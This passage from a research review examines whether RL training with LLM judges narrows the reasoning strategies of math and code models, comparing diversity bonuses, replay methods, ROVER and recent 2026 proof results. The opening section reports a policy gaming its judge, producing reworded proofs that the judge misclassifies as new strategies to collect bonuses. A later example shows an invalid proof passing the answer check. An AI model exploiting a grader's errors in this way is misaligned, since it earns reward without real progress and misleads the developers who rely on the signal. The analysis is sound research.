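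This can happen even if the policy has no information about the judge. The policy's wording varies by chance, the judge puts some variants in groups of their own, and training makes those variants more common. If the judge sorted eight rewritten induction proofs into eight groups, their total bonus would be 8, while four induction proofs and four telescoping proofs, correctly sorted, would get a total of 4. A second judge that makes different mistakes would count the eight rewritten proofs as one strategy.

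Normalization can greatly amplify such a mistake. If all eight proofs are correct and the algorithm normalizes the rewards as in ordinary GRPO, the misclassified proof gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the entire training signal comes from the judge's error.

The disagreement between the judges is fairly strong evidence for this explanation. The bonus runs came out 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below the average of three plain GRPO runs. Each formula's result comes from a single model, but all three results agree. However, the bonus hardly raised even Qwen's count, which was between 0.05 below and 0.08 above its count for plain GRPO. The policy seems to have replaced real variety with variety that only Qwen recognised, without producing much more variety in total.

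Faster learning might explain part of the loss. The bonus runs had higher pass@1 than plain GRPO after the same number of steps, and plain GRPO also loses more strategies as training goes on. But a different bonus based on equations gave almost the same pass@1 (29.3%) with an average coverage of 1.753, so a model can reach similar accuracy without losing as many strategies.

### Can both results be right?

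The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the results above | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B base |
| Judge in training | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Use of the groups | Shrinks the advantages of common strategies | Adds a bonus to the reward of correct solutions |
| Effect when every rollout is correct | None | Can determine the whole update |
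| Main measure | Pass@k, for k up to 256 | Strategies among 16 correct solutions |
| Comparison for strategies | Untrained model only | Untrained model and plain GRPO |

The two papers may appear to conflict only because they used different measures. In Lee and colleagues' results, the linear bonus scored 66.2% on pass@32, against 64.4% for plain GRPO, which looks like a modest success. If they had measured only pass@32, their paper might have agreed with Hu and colleagues' earlier one. A judge from outside the training loop might also have shown that Hu and colleagues' policy lost strategies while its pass@k rose.

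The difference in design could also matter. Because Hu and colleagues adjust the advantages after normalization, sorting errors have no effect on solved problems and only a limited effect on the rest. Their judge may also have made fewer errors, since it was much larger than the policy model and had instructions to keep the groups broad. Lee and colleagues tested the bonus on only one model size and caution that larger models may behave differently.

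Training one policy with each method and comparing the two at equal accuracy would help to settle the matter. An outside judge would count strategies, and people would check a sample. Until then, neither result refutes the other. I would put more weight on the negative result as a warning about judges, because that study measured strategies directly and included a plain GRPO run.

Both studies used the judge to sort solutions into categories and checked correctness separately. The reward didn't include the judge's rating of a proof's quality, so neither study directly tests whether judges favour conventional derivations. A related bias could still enter through the sorting, since an unusual proof loses its bonus if the judge classifies it as a familiar type.

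For some tasks, a program can guard against false claims of variety. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains a model to solve optimization problems by writing code and declaring which strategy the code uses. Correct solutions that use a neglected strategy earn a larger bonus, but a solution whose declaration fails a check earns no bonus and is left out when the algorithm works out how common each strategy is. There is no equally simple way to check which strategy a written proof uses.

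### Asking for a second method

A judge can also select examples for the policy to imitate. Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, start with problems that the policy already solves reliably, where Uniqueness-Aware RL has the least effect. They show the policy one of its own solutions, labelled as the first method, and ask for a genuinely different second one. An answer check and a 9-billion-parameter judge then screen the new attempts. The judge looks for logical errors and rates each attempt's similarity to the first method from 0 to 100, and the algorithm discards anything rated 95 or above. The policy trains on the least similar attempt that remains, together with a short conventional solution so that it doesn't forget the old approach.

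The policy was Qwen3.5-2B, trained on 1,000 of the hardest MATH problems. A different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then sorted the correct solutions by method. On 330 MATH problems, the solutions used an average of 0.25 more methods per problem than after plain GRPO. The gain was 0.10 on 130 harder problems from another collection, Omni-MATH, for a version that began with plain GRPO and added the second-method step later.

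This is better evidence than a rise in pass@k, because a judge that wasn't used in training counted the methods. The count may understate the gain on MATH, where the policy had fewer correct solutions in which a second method could appear. But training was unstable, and accuracy was much lower. At one point in training, pass@1 on MATH was 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for plain GRPO, although the two training methods' best pass@16 scores were close (89.8% and 91.0%).

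The judge in this design sorts solutions and can also reject them as unsound. If it applies a stricter standard of justification to unusual arguments, it will filter out the examples that the method is meant to supply. The increase in methods suggests that enough of these examples got through, but a fairer judge might have let through more.

### Paying for different text

Measuring variety without a judge takes the least compute of the ways to reward it. DQO, for example, converts each rollout into an embedding and rewards a group whose embeddings point in different directions. Its bonus is based on the determinant of the table of pairwise similarities. For two rollouts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it rises from 0.19 to 0.75 as the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

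DIVER, another method, gives each correct rollout a bonus for differing from the others in its group. One version measures difference by overlap in wording, and the other by the share of a solution's equations that appear in no other rollout. Lee and colleagues trained models with both methods and counted the strategies that remained.

| Training | 3B model, average of three runs | 7B model, one run |
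|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.707 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.690 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.613 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.753 | 1.573 |

After training with any of the methods, the models used fewer strategies than the untrained model. For the 3B model, the differences from plain GRPO were within the normal variation between runs. For the 7B model, all three methods did worse than plain GRPO, but this is less certain because each had only one run. Claude Sonnet 5 also counted strategies in one set of 3B models, and by that count no method clearly improved on plain GRPO either.

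DIVER nevertheless kept up the kinds of variety that it rewarded. To see how, Lee and colleagues split the average difference in wording into two parts:

average difference = (share of pairs with the same strategy × their average difference) + (share of pairs with different strategies × their average difference)

Suppose 75% of pairs of solutions share a strategy. If the average difference within those pairs rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while pairs with different strategies stay at 0.8, the overall average rises from 0.65 to 0.725 without any new strategy. Similarly, 80.6% of the increase between training steps 25 and 100 came from solutions with the same strategy becoming more different in wording. The equation bonus also mainly added variety within a strategy.

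These results make it hard to interpret gains in variety measured only in equations. Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, raised the share of distinct equations among correct solutions from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215, averaged over four benchmarks. It also raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points for three models. The rise in pass@64 is useful in itself, but the equations could have become more varied while the strategies stayed the same.

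### Keeping old solutions in the training data

A bonus for rarity can only reward a strategy that appears among the rollouts. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* shows how quickly a strategy can become rare in a simplified model with 300 possible responses, including two equally rewarded groups of correct ones. In 832 of 900 simulated runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that it was expected to appear less than once per batch of rollouts. It rose back above that level within the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs. The simulation used ordinary training, but a bonus couldn't have helped in any step where the rare group was absent.

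The paper's remedy is to save varied correct solutions from the base model before training. During training, the algorithm replays a saved solution only if the model being trained has become less likely than the base model to write it. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised average pass@8 on six benchmarks from 45.4% under GRPO to 46.9%. The paper measures variety in wording, equations and embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the model still used different strategies after training.

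EliteReplay, by Moussa and colleagues, does measure the strategies used in database queries. Before training, the base model searches for correct queries that take different approaches. A language model labels the approaches, and a program records structural features such as nested subqueries. The labels and features define a grid, and each cell keeps at most one correct query. The search targets approaches that are still missing, so the resulting archive contains more rare approaches than ordinary sampling would find.

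During training, the policy optimizes a weighted mixture of the two goals:

loss = 0.95 × (GRPO loss) + 0.05 × (loss on archived queries)

The second term falls as the policy becomes more likely to write the archived queries. Neither the reward nor the final count of strategies involves a judge.

On questions from BIRD, the collection used in training, the policy kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, compared with 34% to 39% for plain GRPO and three other methods. On Spider, a collection with different databases, it kept 60%, compared with 30% to 37%. Sampling error alone can't easily explain gaps of more than 20 points. Pass@1 on BIRD was 52.5%, at the low end of the 52% to 56% range for all the trained models, so the extra variety came with little loss of accuracy.

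Two further runs show which parts of the method matter. The table gives the number of distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts on BIRD.

| Training | Pass@1 | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary samples from the base model | 51.7% | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 3.0 |

Fine-tuning on the archive beforehand did not preserve variety for long, since the model ended with 3.0 strategies, the same as with plain GRPO. Replaying ordinary samples throughout training preserved most of the variety, and the search for rare approaches added more. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, where a program can verify both the answer and the strategy. Applying the method to proofs would probably require a judge to label the archive, but the labelling would happen before training, so the policy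 couldn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Several solutions to each problem

Ju and colleagues tried to broaden the range of a model's solutions before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems with three solutions each, choosing both the problems and the solutions with their Reasoning Path Divergence measure. They fine-tuned another copy on 300 problems with one solution each. Pass@1 was similar. Pass@16 was 2.8 percentage points higher for the copy trained on three solutions per problem, averaged over three benchmarks. It was 5 points higher on AIME 2024, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is one and a half problems.

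The choice of problems seems to have mattered more than the choice of solutions. On the hardest MATH problems, choosing varied solutions to random problems raised pass@16 by only 0.2 points over choosing random solutions. Choosing problems that had varied solutions, then choosing the solutions at random, raised it by 1.1 points. Doing both raised it by about 2 points.

Ju and colleagues measured variety with Reasoning Path Divergence itself and with Self-BLEU, rather than by counting strategies. The results depended on difficulty. The model trained on several solutions was more varied than the comparison model by both measures on problems solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but less varied by both on problems solved at least 13 times.

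The advantage in pass@16 remained after a later round of reinforcement learning. On the hardest MATH problems, the model that had started with several solutions reached 82.1%, against 79.1% for the other. This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning on the EliteReplay archive gave no lasting protection, because a model can keep a lead in pass@k without keeping its strategies. Counting strategies before and after the reinforcement learning would show whether this model kept them.

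### Changing what the policy learns from

ROVER changes the training algorithm itself, without using a judge or an archive. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat a solution as a path through a tree, where each token is a choice of branch. They define a token's value as the chance of reaching a correct answer if every later token were chosen at random. A token with a value above zero can still lead to a correct answer, so a policy that always takes the highest-valued token always reaches a correct answer if one exists. To keep several paths open, ROVER instead samples tokens with probabilities that rise with their values.

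In a small test, the policy wrote three-letter strings, and four of the 64 possible strings earned a reward. A standard algorithm settled on one of the four, while ROVER found all of them. The idea is much harder to apply to a language model, because random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so the true values would all be close to zero. The practical version estimates values from changes in the model's own probabilities, so the proof for the simple case doesn't guarantee its performance.

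He and colleagues did measure strategies. They took up to 32 correct solutions to each AIME 2024 problem from models based on Qwen3-8B and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet decide which were equivalent. ROVER produced 6.8% more distinct strategies than GRPO and 17.6% more than the average of all the baselines. But ROVER also had a higher pass@1 on this exam, 30.6% against 16.8% for GRPO. If its models therefore supplied more correct solutions per problem, the extra solutions could explain some of the 6.8% difference.

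Some of the counted strategies may also be invalid. In one printed example, the problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns to 99. GRPO found two strategies and ROVER found four. ROVER's fourth strategy reaches the correct answer of 45 by limiting the top-left digit to 5 through 9 and counting nine grids for each. The problem's sample grid has 0 in that position, so the argument is wrong. The answer check accepted it, and the judge counted it as a new strategy.

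*F-GRPO* (2026) also reports a gain in strategic variety, from a variant of GRPO tested on Qwen2.5-7B. With eight rollouts per problem, the variant produced correct solutions that GPT-5.1 scored higher for strategic variety than plain GRPO's on all four benchmarks it judged. The variant's average pass@256 in mathematics was 70.3%, about the same as plain GRPO's 70.1% with 32 rollouts per problem. At least part of the narrowing therefore seems avoidable without a judge in the reward, though a judge was still needed to measure the gain in variety.

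## What narrower reasoning costs

Losing a strategy does harm only if the remaining strategies can't solve the problems it could. For example, induction can prove a formula for a sum but can't find one, so the solver has to guess the formula first. Telescoping often produces the formula. If the formula is hard to guess, a model that only tries induction could attempt the problem ten times and get no further than it did the first time.

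### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose a strategy can solve 60% of problems, and each attempt at those problems succeeds half the time. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Ten attempts with the same strategy solve 59.9% of problems, because repeating it doesn't help with the other 40%. A model with several equally good strategies that fail independently can solve many more problems by dividing ten attempts among them.

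| How the ten attempts are divided | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| One strategy, ten attempts | 59.9% |
| Two strategies, five attempts each | 82.5% |
| Five strategies, two attempts each | 95.0% |
| Ten strategies, one attempt each | 97.2% |

A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time in every row, so single-attempt accuracy would not reveal the difference.

Real strategies rarely fail independently. For example, a model that misreads the problem will fail with any method. Suppose the second strategy also works on 60% of problems overall, but on only a quarter of those where the first one fails. Five attempts with each then solve 69.3% of problems, compared with 59.9% for ten attempts with one strategy and 82.5% if the two failed independently. If both strategies fail on the same problems, adding the second doesn't help.

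A weaker alternative strategy can be worth having if there are enough attempts. Suppose it works on 20% of problems, independently of whether the stronger strategy works. With two attempts, using the stronger strategy twice solves 45% of problems, while trying each once solves 37%. With ten attempts, the stronger strategy alone solves 59.9%, while an even split solves 66.2%. Variety therefore matters most to a user who can make many attempts and recognise a correct one.

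### More approaches in sets of the same size

Lee and colleagues tested this with problems that have several known approaches. They gave a model a written plan for one approach at a time and had it generate several solutions from each plan. They then built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that followed one, two or four plans. Because they chose the plans at random, a single solution was equally likely to be correct whichever kind of set it came from.

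Each set was scored by its most common answer, by the solution a reward model rated highest, and by pass@k. The table shows accuracy for sets of 16, first with one approach and then with four.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 58.1% → 64.9% | 45.0% → 57.4% | 65.2% → 71.6% |
| Reward model's choice | 67.0% → 72.7% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 72.6% → 78.8% |
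| Pass@16 | 81.7% → 86.2% | 69.3% → 77.0% | 83.9% → 89.2% |

All nine gains are statistically significant. The second approach usually added more than the third and fourth together.

Varying the approach helped most when the final answer was chosen by majority vote. For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, voting over four solutions from four approaches was slightly more accurate (45.6% and 66.0%) than voting over 16 solutions from one approach. This is likely because solutions from the same approach tend to reach the same wrong answer, which can then win the vote. Different approaches are more likely to lead to different wrong answers, while their correct solutions all agree.

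The gains were smaller when the model generated the approaches itself than in the main test, where GPT-5.2 supplied approaches already known to work. With 16 solutions from GPT-4o-mini, going from one self-generated approach to four raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.4% to 69.8% and pass@16 from 84.6% to 86.7%. Accuracy when the reward model chose the solution rose by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

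The test is good evidence that variety has value in itself, but it probably overstates what a policy loses in training. Its one-approach sets used a randomly chosen approach, whereas training usually concentrates a policy on an approach that often succeeds. A fairer estimate would compare four approaches with the policy's best one.

### Approaches within the model's reach

An alternative approach is useful only if the model can carry it out. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on responses that each contained three solutions to a problem. The first copy's training solutions used different approaches, while the second's presented one approach in three formats. When asked for a single solution, the two copies were about equally accurate (69.0% and 68.3%, respectively).

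When asked for three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, the copy trained on different approaches got 67.6% of its solutions right, against 55.5% for the other copy. Among problems with several valid approaches, it led by 11.7 points on those where the original Qwen3-4B could follow the approaches to the right answer. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could, it led by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5).

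The copy trained on different approaches got at least one of its three solutions right on 69.8% of the OlympiadBench problems, only 2.2 points above its average per solution. The three were nearly always all right or all wrong, so the gain doesn't seem to come from one approach succeeding where another had failed. The model wrote all three in a single response and could see its earlier answers, so it may have used the second approach to check the first, which is also useful but different from raising the chance of success through independent attempts.

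### Strategies that training can no longer find

Variety also affects what a policy can learn next, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the policy samples. Suppose induction always fails on a training problem and telescoping works half the time. The policy samples 16 solutions, and an answer check scores them. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

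| Share of rollouts that use telescoping | Chance that at least one of 16 is correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under GRPO, a single success in such a group gets a large advantage of +3.87, while each failure gets −0.26. A rare strategy can therefore recover quickly if the policy still uses it occasionally. But the policy may stop using telescoping while it trains on easy problems, where induction works just as well, and then reach a hard problem that needs telescoping.

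A judge could make this better or worse, because partial credit provides a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. It could reinforce a promising but unfinished telescoping attempt. But if it credits only the steps of an official induction proof, it will reinforce induction on a problem that induction can't solve.

These drawbacks were small over the lengths of training that Lee and colleagues tried. After 100 steps of GRPO on an answer check, their 7B model used fewer strategies, but its pass@1 on OlympiadBench rose from 19.1% to 37.1% and its pass@32 from 66.5% to 71.7%, so it solved more problems even with 32 attempts at each. With their 3B model, a drawback may have appeared later. From step 100 to step 200, pass@1 rose from an average of 28.4% to 31.4%, while pass@32 fell from 65.1% to 63.7%. The step-200 figures come from only one run, so the fall in pass@32 may be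 chance.

Hu and colleagues measured up to 256 attempts and found clearer losses after plain GRPO. Their Uniqueness-Aware RL avoided these losses. Neither study had a judge scoring the quality of solutions, so the losses and benefits they found are effects of training in general.

### Benefits of a dominant strategy

For a user who wants one answer, variety can be a drawback. Suppose that, on some type of problem, induction succeeds in 80% of attempts and telescoping in 40%. A policy that uses them in a 70:30 ratio is right 68% of the time, while one that always uses induction is right 80% of the time. But if the judge prefers telescoping and the policy narrows to that instead, accuracy falls to 40%. Textbook methods are often in textbooks because they work on many problems, so a judge that favours them may usually raise accuracy.

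The best strategy can also differ from problem to problem. A policy that picks the best one for each problem would have the lowest possible strategy coverage, 1, but would still use many strategies overall. So a policy can have low coverage and still reason flexibly. Low coverage hurts performance when the policy picks the wrong strategy and would pick it again on the next attempt.

The techniques a policy uses by default also differ from those it can use when asked. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues sampled four solutions per problem from each of 13 recent models and had a language model group the correct ones by technique. They also asked the models to solve problems with particular techniques taken from human solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model and the best at using a requested technique, but it ranked tenth for the variety of techniques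 it used by default.

Asking for several methods in one response raised the average number of methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39. Models' success at this correlated strongly with their ability to follow a requested technique (a rank correlation of 0.90) and hardly at all with their default variety (0.07). So a prompt can recover some strategies that a model seldom uses on its own. It would not help ordinary training, where the rollouts come from the model's default behaviour, unless the developer also changed the training prompts.

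Asking for several methods lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop in one of their four models, Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 95.0% of problems when asked for one solution and 86.2% when asked for several, even though any correct solution counted. The other three models changed by less than three points, so the drop isn't inevitable.

### Unfamiliar problems

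An early warning about repetition came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the problems within hours of their release in March 2025, and eventually covered 11 models in *Proof or Bluff?*. Each model attempted all six problems four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the proofs. The best model earned 30% of the points, and most earned less than 5%.

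The graders noticed that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, so on those problems the last three attempts added little to the first. Flash-Thinking, a Google model, was an exception. It tried several strategies within one response, but explored each too briefly to reach a valid conclusion.

The researchers did not report how often models repeated a strategy, and faulty logic was a more common error than choosing the wrong strategy. They suspected that training on final answers had caused some of the models' other habits, such as ending proofs with an unnecessary boxed answer, but they did not test whether it had also caused the repetition. A base model might have repeated strategies just as much, since any model may default to one approach on a problem it can't solve.

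*Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed models known solutions and asked for a new one. The models' success varied considerably, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best.

Models have since become much stronger, and some of their correct solutions differ from the usual human ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* also compared the models' correct solutions with published human solutions to the same competition problems. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions matched no group of human solutions, ranging from 14% to 32% across models. 31% of the human solutions matched no solution from any model.

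The mismatches were common in number theory and geometry. In number theory, models often used obscure techniques from the literature, and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's correct solutions matched no human group. In geometry, models often calculated with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers where people had used other methods. For GPT-5.4, 47% of geometry solutions had no human match.

These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that training leaves models able to write only the standard human solution. Petrov and colleagues caution that the unmatched solutions aren't evidence of new mathematics, because their collection of human solutions is incomplete. The percentages also depend on how finely the language model divided techniques. A solution that is unusual for people can also be routine for a model. If GPT-5.4 used coordinates for every geometry problem, many of its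 solutions would match no human group, but its reasoning would still be narrow.

The 31% is harder to interpret as evidence of harm. The models may have lost those strategies in training, never learned them, or found better ones. Petrov and colleagues tested only the finished models, not earlier versions, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also doesn't show that any model failed a problem because it lacked a human technique.

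### Open problems in 2026

Research problems are a harder test because no one knows beforehand which strategy will work. AI systems have now solved some of the most famous ones. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written its results in the proof language Lean.

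On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independent proof checkers had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

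In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, an unreleased version of Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and none worked. When prompted to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which searched in much more depth. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they improved a related result. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2% by combining several existing lines of research.

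So 650 ideas weren't enough without the work to develop them. The olympiad model similarly explored each strategy too briefly. But the failed ideas may also have helped the deeper search, and no one tested whether it would have succeeded with fewer strategies.

The amount of human guidance also varied. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites *Quanta* magazine's report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, with repeated expert guidance, while OpenAI obtained most of a set of 377 results in October from a single prompt each. An expert who redirects a model can supply strategies the model would not have tried on its own.

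These successes rule out the claim that current training leaves models too narrow to solve major open problems, but they don't show whether judges narrowed the models. The accounts don't compare models trained with and without a judge's scores, or count the strategies each model could use. A less narrow model might have found the same proofs sooner, or proved conjectures that are still open.

A system of many agents can also try varied approaches even if the underlying policy is narrow, because its coordinator can assign a different one to each agent, much as Lee and colleagues did with their written plans. Judging could still affect the search, since the copies of Claude refereed one another's work and could have rejected a promising but unusual idea before it reached a formal proof. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether this happened.

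A failure from the same year is just as hard to interpret. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The human technique teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

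A narrow range of ideas could explain this result, but so could poorly chosen experiments, weak analysis, or giving up on a good idea too early. To isolate the effect of judges, Epoch AI would have needed models that differed only in whether a judge had scored their reasoning in training. It could then have counted the distinct ideas each model tried and checked whether the models that tried more ideas came closer to the human technique.

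### Proofs that people can check

A familiar method also makes a solution easier to check. A teacher who has read hundreds of induction proofs knows where to look for mistakes. Petrov and colleagues point out that a less varied model is more likely to give different users similar solutions. For a tutor or a routine engineering calculation, this consistency can matter more than having a second strategy.

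The Riemann proof is an extreme example of the opposite. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) independently checked the Lean code, and every step passed. Rubinstein also began a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Within days of the proof's release, people could be confident that it was correct, but they were far from understanding it.

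Formal checking therefore weakens one argument for conventional derivations, but people still need a proof they can follow if they want to learn from it or use its ideas elsewhere.

Developers may not have to narrow a policy to get readable proofs. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for proofs that were easier to follow, nearly every model's proofs became simpler. The median drop in accuracy was 1.8 points, and the largest was 14.7. Simple proofs aren't the same as conventional ones, but the small median drop suggests that developers could often ask for a readable solution when someone needs one and leave the policy free to use other strategies the rest of the time.
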